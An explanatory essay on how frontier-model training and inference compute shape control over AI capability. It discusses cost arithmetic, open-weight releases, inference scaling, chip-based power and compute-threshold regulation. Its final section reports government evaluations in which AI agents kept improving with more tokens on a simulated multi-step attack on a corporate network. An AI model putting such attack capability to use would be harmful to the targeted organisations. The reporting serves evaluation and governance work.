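# Who Controls AI Capability: Few Trainers of Frontier Models, Many Servers

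## What training and serving a model involve

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its capabilities depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and then leaves unchanged. Running the finished model to answer requests is a separate activity, called inference or serving. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, but one organisation can also serve a model that another trained. Very few organisations can train a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability available at a given date), but far more can run one if they have the weights and enough chips.

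### From text to weights

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a passage. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The program repeats this across an enormous body of text. Meta trained the largest of its LLaMA models on 1.4 trillion tokens (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*).

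This yields a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training addresses this, and much of it is now reinforcement learning: the model writes several answers to a problem, a person or a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training therefore includes a lot of inference. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) lists three uses of compute in a reinforcement-learning stage: generating the answers, evaluating them with a reference copy of the model, and updating the weights. Enough of this training produces a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate working before it answers.

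In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Oxford researcher Toby Ord compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the hours the employee then spends on a particular job. A report written in a thousand minutes is usually better than one written in ten.

### What happens when a request arrives

The server splits the user's text into tokens and uses the model's weights to compute a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This doesn't change the weights, so a copy works as well as the original. Anyone who sends the weights to another company or posts them on the internet also passes on the model's capability.

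The file is large, though. *A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two of Nvidia's A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At every step the chips must read all those weights from memory, whether they are producing a token for one user or for a hundred. Operators therefore process many users' requests together, a technique called batching, so that each read of the weights serves all of them.

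Who can serve a model depends on who has its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights or shares them with a few chosen partners, and everyone else pays to use the model as a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, even if the licence restricts how they use them. Some people run such a model on their own machines, while others pay an inference provider, a company that runs models for customers and usually charges by the token. Many developers and inference providers rent their chips from a cloud company. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China, and that most major developers of large models belong to one of these three or have a computing partnership with one. The three, along with Meta and Oracle, are often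 called hyperscalers, meaning the largest owners of data centres.

### Counting the operations

A simple piece of arithmetic relates the cost of training to the cost of serving. It goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2 operations per parameter. Serving needs only this forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and this costs about twice as much again. That gives 6 operations per parameter for every training token:

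- Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. Each token the model processes afterwards takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so the training run uses as much computation as processing 60 trillion tokens. That is three times the number of training tokens, and the ratio is the same for a model of any size because the parameter count cancels out.

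How soon a developer serves 60 trillion tokens depends on demand. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) mentions popular models with a demand of billions of tokens a day. Serving 60 trillion would take about 33 years at five billion tokens a day, but two months at a trillion a day.

The formulas are rough. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for the training factor and uses 6. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, the parameter count in the formulas is the number of active parameters. The 100 billion in the example could belong to a model that stores many times more, all of which a server would still have to hold in memory. Long texts also add operations, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a model as wide as the largest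 LLaMA would need a tenth more operations per token once the text reached about 10,000 tokens, and twice the original number at about 98,000. This hardly mattered for the short answers of 2020, but it matters for a reasoning model that writes at length. Operations are also only a proxy for cost, since a chip waiting for memory costs as much per hour as a busy one.

Developers can use more computation in training to reduce the computation needed for serving. A smaller model trained on more text can match a larger one and needs less computation for each answer. In an example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants the quality of a conventionally trained model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead cuts total computation by 17%. Meta followed this reasoning when it built LLaMA. The organisation that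 trains a model therefore largely determines how much computation other people need to run it.

### One large bill and many small ones

Training a model takes one large computation that can't be divided into smaller, independently useful ones. Touvron and colleagues needed about 21 days on 2,048 A100 chips for their largest model, with all the chips working on the same set of weights. A developer with a hundredth of those chips would have needed nearly six years. Stopping early would have produced a worse model, and a thousandth of a training run does not provide a thousandth of the benefit.

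Requests, by contrast, are largely independent of one another. In the example above, a thousand-token answer takes one sixty-billionth of the computation used in training. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that an efficient operator could serve Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, for about $1.31 per million tokens, or roughly an eighth of a cent per thousand-token answer. The operator still needs enough chips to hold the whole model, which is expensive for the largest models, but its customers can buy as few tokens as they like.

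GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, already took far more computation to train than to answer a request. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, training took several thousand petaflop/s-days (each is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second), while generating 100 pages of output could take about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth of electricity. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) compares this to the software business, where a large upfront cost and a low cost per additional customer tend to leave only a handful of firms.

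Sastry and colleagues judged early in 2024 that inference, rather than training, already took the majority of AI computation, because so many people were using the models. They cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload. That figure dates from 2021 and covers uses such as search and voice recognition, so it is weak evidence about language models.

### How the layers separated, 2020 to 2024

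GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and at first outsiders could use it only through OpenAI. In June 2020 the company began selling access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text and get text back. OpenAI (2020), in *OpenAI API*, gave three reasons for keeping the weights: sales would pay for research, the models were too expensive for anyone except larger companies to run, and a service let OpenAI respond to misuse. It admitted only approved customers, reviewed their software before launch, and said it would cut off harmful uses. OpenAI made an exception that September, when it announced a licence allowing Microsoft to use GPT-3 in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

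In February 2023 Meta instead offered the LLaMA weights to researchers case by case, under a licence that its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes as noncommercial. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, as the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) complained in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. The version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and ran on a single chip. By 11 March it also ran on a laptop, using a program called llama.cpp. Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, had written the program, which could store each weight in four bits and so shrink that version to under 8 gigabytes. Willison (2023) tried it and observed in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that companies like OpenAI had previously had some limited control over how people used such models, but that on one's own hardware "even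 those controls are gone". Someone else soon ran the smallest LLaMA on a phone, at 26 seconds per token. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes llama.cpp as the basis of widely used tools for running models at home, such as Ollama and LM Studio. None of this made it possible to train a model like LLaMA on a laptop.

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer (inference-time compute). OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports scores on a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students of 74% with one attempt per problem and 93% when a scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. Raising performance by increasing inference-time compute is called inference scaling. Around the same time, the press reported that models much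 larger than GPT-4 were bringing only modest gains. Ord suggests that the two developments together may mark a change of era, though he concedes that people dispute the reports. If a model's ability depends partly on how much computation its user can pay for, owning the chips that serve models may matter more than it used to, and owning the weights somewhat less.

### Three kinds of control

Control over AI capability can mean deciding whether a capability exists, who may use it, or how much of it they can use. With GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, OpenAI decided all three. With LLaMA, Meta decided that the model would exist but within weeks lost control over who used it. How much anyone could use then depended on their hardware, and a phone that needs 26 seconds per token can produce far less than a data centre.

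Access and quantity also differ in how easily someone can take them back. Weights are a file, and once copies are in circulation no one can recall them all. Chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, and Sastry and colleagues point out that this makes it possible to keep people from getting them. The results for o1 make quantity harder to separate from existence, because a user who can afford a thousand attempts may solve problems that a user with one attempt cannot. But o1 was also a product of training, and no amount of spending on inference would have got the same results from a model that lacked the ability. How much control do the few organisations that train frontier models have over what AI can do for everyone else, and how much of that control passes to whoever has the most chips to run those models?

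## Arguments about what inference scaling does to power

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025, revised October 2025), Toby Ord argues that whether inference scaling takes power away from the organisations that train models depends on how developers use the extra computation. A developer can use it to answer each customer's request, which Ord calls inference-at-deployment, or use it internally and train a better model on the results, which he calls inference-during-training. Developers do both, but Ord considers them separately because their effects differ so much.

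The revision is more cautious than the original. In February, Ord expected inference scaling to "derail" rules based on training compute, but by October he thought it might undermine them. The February version also gave a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training (0.7 of an order of magnitude). In October Ord gave only a range, 3 to 10 times, and warned that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases in inference.

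### Longer thinking for customers

If pre-trained models stay near the level of GPT-5 and further gains come from spending 100 times as much computation on each answer, stealing a model's weights becomes less attractive, because the thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for serving. Similarly, a company that downloads an open-weight model gets less for free if most of the model's ability comes from chips that the company must rent.

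This holds for someone who wants to serve millions of people, but not for someone with a few hard questions. Ord added that exception in October with biological and chemical weapons in mind. His appendix explains it by adding up training and inference operations, leaving out constant factors and post-training. His rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, so inference uses more computation than training after about 10 billion requests. If a developer at that point makes every answer ten times longer, its total computation is multiplied by 5.5. For a developer with 100 million requests, the same change adds only 9%. A thief with a hundred questions could use a million times the usual number of tokens on each and still need only a hundredth of the computation used in training, though today's methods would probably stop helping long before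 that.

Rich users gain for a similar reason. Extra computation in pre-training gives every customer the same better model, but customers can buy extra inference individually, and can spend 1,000 times the usual amount on one difficult mathematics problem. OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the tier with the most inference. Ord said in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI had left the era Andy Warhol described, in which the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke.

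So far inference scaling favours those with money and chips, but it could also make the industry less concentrated. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the economic case for expecting concentration among companies that train models. Like Ord's comparison with the software business, it starts from the large fixed cost of training and the low cost of each answer, which favour a company with many customers (economies of scale). The paper adds that one model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, and that adapting it to each use costs little extra (economies of scope).

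They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computation that trained Google's Gemini Ultra, and a price of $1 per 100,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was probably close to what it cost OpenAI to produce them. If each customer uses a million tokens a year and the training bill is spread over one year, a firm with 1 million customers spends $140 per customer, of which $130 is for training and $10 for answers. A firm with 10 million customers spends $23. If every answer takes 100 times as many tokens, the totals become $1,130 and $1,013, so the small firm spends about 12% more per customer than the large one, instead of six times as much. This is why Ord thinks that inference scaling might leave more room for smaller companies.

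But the example assumes that the fixed cost of training stays constant. Korinek and Vipra cite growth of about 3.1-fold a year in developers' spending on computation for frontier models. At that rate, the fixed cost would also be about a hundred times larger after four years, and the sixfold gap would return.

The market Korinek and Vipra described in November 2024 was far from a monopoly. Sixteen laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of answering queries. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which firms with nearly identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of one more unit. Such prices leave nothing to pay for training. Unless investors keep making up the difference, some of those firms will have to stop training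 frontier models, so fierce competition in 2024 is compatible with the later concentration that Korinek and Vipra feared.

A small firm that only serves models is at a disadvantage because large operators can batch more requests together, which lowers their cost per token. Splitting Infinity's blog essay *Economic futures for LLM inference* points out that every operator also buys chips from a supply chain in which one near-monopolist sells to the next and each adds a margin. The essay treats an oligopoly in serving as possible, but gives more weight to a future in which everyone catches up with the frontier and competition pushes prices down to cost.

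Location also matters less in this scenario. A big training run works best on one site, which may need its own power station, while inference can be spread over many smaller sites. This helps smaller owners of chips and takes some leverage away from governments. Ord's example of this leverage, in February, was a government offering a laboratory faster approval for a power plant in return for some control. By October he had added that export controls on chips and checks on cloud customers would probably work less well, since more companies could supply the computation.

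### Longer thinking inside the company

When the extra inference goes into training, most of these effects reverse. In the simplest method, a developer has a model reason at great length about mathematics and programming problems, checks its answers automatically, and adds the best ones to the next model's training data. Ord finds this fairly uninteresting for governance, since it mainly lets pre-training resume growing after good human text runs short. He is more interested in repeating the process many times, which he calls iterated distillation and amplification. A developer amplifies a model by giving it far more inference, then distils the result by training a new model to produce the same answers without the extra inference. The developer then amplifies the new model, and the cycle repeats.

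DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its neural network estimated which move a strong player would choose in a given position and who would win. It began with random weights, so its first estimates were worthless. DeepMind amplified it with a search program that called the network thousands of times to look ahead, and had two amplified copies play 25,000 games against each other. DeepMind then trained the network to predict, without searching, the moves the search had favoured and the results of the games. The new network played better than the old one, and better still with search, so its games were better training material for the next round. After 40 days the program with search had an Elo rating (a scale of playing strength) of 5,185, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without search the network still rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

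The rating without search matters most for control. DeepMind had already paid for the search that taught the network, and the resulting file could play Go at a professional level with hardly any inference. A company that did this with a language model would move a cost that every user pays into the fixed cost of training. Few companies could afford that training, and the weights would again be worth stealing. But search still added 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search, so an owner of many chips would keep an advantage even over someone with an identical copy of the weights.

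Nobody knows how far language models could climb in this way. Most questions people ask a chatbot don't have an outcome as clear as winning a game of Go. Ord notes that progress might also level off early, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. In October 2025 he added that no laboratory had visibly succeeded. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord by a research organisation that tracks AI trends, treats a single round of distillation, in which small models are trained on a frontier model's written reasoning, as one of the main reasons AI gets cheaper.

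Under inference-at-deployment, a company earns money by selling long answers, so customers see roughly what its systems can do. With iterated distillation, the trainer could instead keep its strongest model to itself and use it to help build the next one. Ord argues that outsiders might then not know how capable the best models were or whether progress was speeding up, and he wants companies to disclose their current capabilities and near-term plans.

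He also says that the EU AI Act requires oversight only once companies place a model on the European market. However, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis which concludes that the Act does cover systems that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how to apply those duties to inference.

Secrecy also has a commercial use. A rival can train its own model on the answers a company sells, and so get some of the benefit of the expensive inference behind them, but it can't do this with answers the company uses only internally.

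### Chips as a workforce

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, bases his argument on the number of chips that a country or company owns. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* he predicted that Chinese models would soon equal American ones on benchmarks, but argued that this would matter less than people feared. He compared a country with few chips to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make a flagship product, but not in large numbers, and has little spare capacity for trying out new ones. Even American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can still train a good one. But if AI systems do the work of employees, the number of chips limits how many of them an economy can run. Heim estimated that the United States had about ten times China's computing capacity and could therefore run about ten times as many.

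He described a feedback loop in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview with Jordan Schneider and the historian Chris Miller. A company that is short of chips might serve 1 million users instead of 10 million. Fewer users bring in less revenue and less training data, and the lost revenue means fewer chips for the next model. The shortage also limits how many experiments the company can run and how many AI agents can help its researchers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the same loop for a company that is ahead: computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more infrastructure. On this account, a lead in serving eventually becomes a lead in training, so it is hard to treat the two layers as separate sources of power.

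Heim and Ord disagree less than they seem to about stolen weights. Heim called theft a shortcut that can reduce or even bypass the need for chips, since the product of tens of thousands of them is only a file. That is true of the chips used for training, but Ord's point is that a thief would still be short of chips for serving, which also follows from Heim's own argument about deployment.

The feedback loop works only if a lack of chips is holding a company back. In the same interview, Miller said that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States. Either Chinese companies had enough chips for the demand they faced, or demand was weak for other reasons. In both cases, more chips would not have brought them more users. Shortages do occur, as later cases show, but a tenfold lead in hardware doesn't automatically produce a tenfold lead in anything else. Similarly,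 ten times as many AI researchers would not necessarily produce ten times the research. The difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could limit what even millions of virtual researchers achieve, according to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, and divides this by the number of tokens in a person's working day. If a GPT-5 token is worth a token of human thought, this is equivalent to about 80 million workers. If the comparison instead uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length, the result is between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate covers only the kinds of work that the model could do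 at all.

### A million copies, divided by a hundred

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000,000 copies of a model, a rival has enough for 100,000, and a university has enough for 50. Someone then finds a way to improve the model by using 100 times as much computation for every answer. The company can now run 10,000 copies, the rival 1,000, and the university one at half speed. The company still has ten times as many copies as its rival. If both were already short of chips and both need the better answers to stay in business, the new method has made each answer a hundred times more expensive for everyone without changing their relative positions.

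Their relative power changes if one of them can no longer run enough copies for some task. Suppose a government wants 5,000 copies working at once to look for intruders on its networks. Before the change, either the company or its rival could supply them, but afterwards only the company can. The ratio between their fleets was ten to one all along, but it made no difference to this customer while both had copies to spare. Inference scaling strengthens Heim's argument here by turning a surplus of chips into a shortage.

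The university used to run 50 experiments side by side and now runs one, which takes twice as long. On a single hard problem, though, its one slow copy of the model does better than any of the 50 earlier copies did. This is the exception Ord makes for people with few questions.

The ratio also changes if the two companies need different amounts of computation for the same result. If the rival's model is worse and needs 1,000 times the original computation to match the company's answers, the rival can run only 100 copies and trails by a hundred to one. In this case, the quality of training determines how much useful work the chips can do. This effect could be large. Another report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, from October 2026, estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient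 open models, though the open models would not always do the same work.

The company could also run 1,000 copies, the same number as its rival, and let each think ten times longer. By Ord's February rule, this would be equivalent to about five times the pre-training. However, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) uses a mathematical model to derive a pattern already seen in experiments, in which accuracy rises by the same amount each time computation multiplies by the same factor. Ten times the chips would then add a fixed number of percentage points to accuracy, and nothing once accuracy has levelled off. Past that point, the company can only use its extra chips to run more copies.

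Any given level of ability also gets cheaper over time. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI gave roughly the same range in its reply to Ord. In one of its examples, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to reach about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December, which cut the cost about threefold in eight months. By September 2026 Epoch AI was reporting that prices fell by a factor of 13 each year across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. At a rate of 5 to 10, the university would be back to 50 copies of the improved model within about two to three years, without buying any more chips. Epoch AI concedes that these rates may make the cheaper models look better than they are, since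 small models trained to imitate large ones do particularly well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere.

Falling prices don't change the ratio between the company and its rival, because both benefit. How much they help the university depends on its goal. Diagnosing a disease requires a certain level of ability, and a two-year delay may be tolerable. If the university wants to compete with the company at research, the company will have advanced further by then. Cheaper answers may not relieve a shortage of chips either. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues expect efficiency to increase demand, as cheaper steam power increased demand for coal in the nineteenth century. World inference capacity is growing more than threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, but at that rate a hundredfold increase in computation per answer would use up about four years of growth.

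*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) goes further and argues that the leaders' advantage will itself fade. In the paper's model, each extra unit of training computation improves a system less than the one before, so even a company whose computing budget grows exponentially faster than everyone else's eventually has little advantage in capability. If this is right, small developers will have systems nearly as capable as the best. But the paper's model describes a system that learns to predict the next token in a fixed body of text. It does not cover reinforcement learning on new kinds of task or companies that use their own inference to improve their training data. Even with a similar system, a small developer could not run as many copies as a large one, so convergence in training would not refute Heim's argument.

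### Rules that count training operations

Governments have mostly tried to identify powerful models by how much computation their training used. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and a since-revoked US executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶. These rules place duties on trainers, which makes sense if training determines what a model can do.

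Inference scaling weakens the link between training compute and capability. Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, that uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. His February rule gives almost exactly that figure, while his October range gives 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. A model whose gains from inference levelled off early might never reach that performance. Ord would still keep the thresholds, because large training runs will probably keep producing the most capable models, and those models benefit from inference too.

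Writers in 2026 have mostly agreed that such thresholds are useful for a first screening but insufficient alone. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, points to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. R1 shows that a model near the frontier can fall below the European threshold. It is weaker evidence about inference, because R1's developers had also trained it to reason and may simply have trained it efficiently. Caparelli Piochi wants developers to declare the largest amount of reasoning that a customer can request, test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum, and keep logs of the reasoning in high-risk uses. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) supports testing at more than one budget, and warns that when a model fails to improve with more computation,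 the test may just have given it no good way to use that computation.

Ansari observes that the European and American thresholds, along with Britain's emerging rules, impose no obligations on inference. The EU's code of practice does tell developers to consider inference in their assessments, as Ord notes. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and found that commercial providers already had the basic technology for fifteen of them. None of the twenty was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. Rules requiring such measures would give cloud companies and others who serve models some of the duties and power that now fall to trainers, but they can't cover someone who runs open weights on their own machines.

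## Experiments on how far inference can stand in for training

Ord's example of a model that performs as if it had a thousand times more training depends on the rate at which inference can substitute for training. Researchers have tried to measure this rate since 2023, and it varies greatly with the task and the model. Their results matter most to someone who already has a good model's weights and wants to know how much extra inference compute would improve its performance.

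### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to use more inference is to let the model reason for longer. Reasoning models have been trained with reinforcement learning to use the extra text to break up a problem, notice mistakes and try again. Each step builds on the one before, so longer reasoning makes the user wait longer.

The model can also answer the same question many times in parallel. If each independent attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1%, that is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000. But the right answer still has to be found among the others. A program that can test each answer, such as a proof checker or a software project's own tests, can find it. A vote works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer 1% of the time and one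 particular wrong answer 5% of the time, adding more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Search mixes the two approaches. The model proposes several next steps, a scoring program rates the partial solutions, and the computer extends the promising ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that IBM's chess machine Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second this way, while AlphaGo used trained networks to guide its search and needed to examine far fewer. Text is harder to search than a board game because it can continue in many more ways and a partial argument can rarely be scored.

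Finally, many copies of a model can work as a team. In 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On its second try, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that two copies developed the main ideas, 13 fed ideas to those two, 30 looked for new ideas and failed, 13 checked arguments, and two helped write the paper. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

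Extra inference helps most when answers are easy to check, because the model can then keep good attempts and retry bad ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI could submit up to 999 answers per question. In half the runs, the testing program reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmitting added 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. The 9 points overstate the gain for a user without a checker, because AISI counted a question as solved if any submission was right, and that user wouldn't know which submission to believe.

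*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model. Generating more answers is a better use of computation than more training if the judge that picks among them is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared five techniques in 2023, including repeated sampling, chains of thought and pruning (removing weights from a trained model). They concluded that each could cut either training or inference compute roughly tenfold, in exchange for a somewhat more than tenfold increase in the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* later quoted this as a rule of thumb. With DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, for example, using about 30 times the inference compute could make up for cutting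 training compute to a tenth.

They made an exception for tasks where results are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests. They thought a million times more inference might make up for a thousand times less training on such tasks. They expected few economically important tasks to be like this, though they listed hacking and chip design as possibilities.

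Two experiments in 2024 tested these ideas on language models. Snell and colleagues gave a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family extra computation at inference on competition mathematics problems, and compared it with a model about 14 times larger under the same total computation. The small model did better on problems where it already had some success. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped little and the larger model did better.

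In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues had an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek repair real software bugs, using each project's own tests to check the fixes. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. This is about the most favourable result for small users, since anyone could download the weights and overtake the leaders by paying for more attempts. But in the experiments without an automatic checker, voting and learned judges stopped helping after a few hundred samples, even though further samples kept producing right answers.

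OpenAI's o3 showed how expensive extra inference could get. In December 2024 it scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, a gain of about 5 points for each tenfold increase. The Arc Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, first estimated that the high-compute version cost around $3,000 per puzzle. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the foundation later revised this to possibly $30,000. Because these estimates differ tenfold, o3 is a poor basis for any exchange rate between training and inference.

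### Dividing the gains of reasoning models

Reinforcement learning made reasoning models better at a given length of answer and also taught them to write much longer ones. In October 2025, Ord tried to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, using Epoch AI's data on two Anthropic models. He assumed that Anthropic had built the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and read off what it would score if it wrote no more than the older model. Any improvement at that length came from training alone, and the rest came with the longer answers.

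Sonnet 3.7 gained 34 points on MATH level 5, a set of competition problems. Training alone accounted for 6 points, and the other 28 came with answers up to 30 times as long, so Ord attributes 82% of the gain to inference. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 9 points came from training and 15 from inference, which was 63% of the gain. On a mock American mathematics exam, training added 4 points and inference 45, or 92% of the gain.

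Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had suggested that about half the improvement came from better training and half from extra inference. They compared the older model with Sonnet 3.7 with its separate reasoning stage switched off. But even then, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from extra inference. Ord's method corrects for this, although one pair of models from one company is weak evidence for a general trend.

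Ord's percentages also don't measure who has control. As with o1, the extra inference was useful only because of training. The older model wasn't trained to make good use of answers 30 times as long, so someone with its weights couldn't have gained the extra 28 points just by paying for more inference.

The returns to reinforcement learning are harder to estimate. In OpenAI's launch chart for o1, 100 times more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord inferred that it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match 100 times more inference. Epoch AI objects that OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's horizontal axis, and that a later study more than doubled the slope by using a better learning algorithm. It adds that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that earlier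 models could not do with any amount of inference.

Rising inference bills don't prove that inference is replacing training either. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models have been taking on longer tasks, which would cost more with human workers too. Spending ten times as much on a task ten times as long doesn't make a model more capable. But if costs grow faster than task length, record results show what is possible rather than what is practical, as Formula 1 does in Ord's comparison.

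### Where the curves flatten

The newer experiments report a curve of performance against spending. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes two ways to reduce such a curve to one number. One is the score at the point where further spending stops helping, which exists only if the curve flattens. The other is the lowest spending that reaches a chosen score.

AISI tested six models on five benchmarks and set the limit on tokens per attempt well above what testers normally allow. When a model's context window was nearly full, the model summarized its earlier work and continued.

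| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | AISI's limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

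The rows are not directly comparable, because the token limit rose by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to more than 600. TerminalBench scores rose 1.3 points with 1.4 times the tokens, a rate of about 9 points per tenfold increase, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. HealthBench scores stayed flat. Perhaps the models lacked medical knowledge that more thinking could not supply, though AISI also suspects problems with its own grading and set-up. The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

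Results also depend on how a user divides the token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten separate attempts, each with a tenth of the tokens, together solved 61% of the questions, while one long attempt solved 42%. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse when AISI split the budget this way. These figures again count a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, so splitting mainly helps users who can check which answers are correct.

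Hacking tasks have shown the steadiest gains. All ten models that AISI tested on short security exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes AISI's tests on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill. In later tests on the same network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plateaued early and Claude Mythos Preview did so after completing most of the steps.

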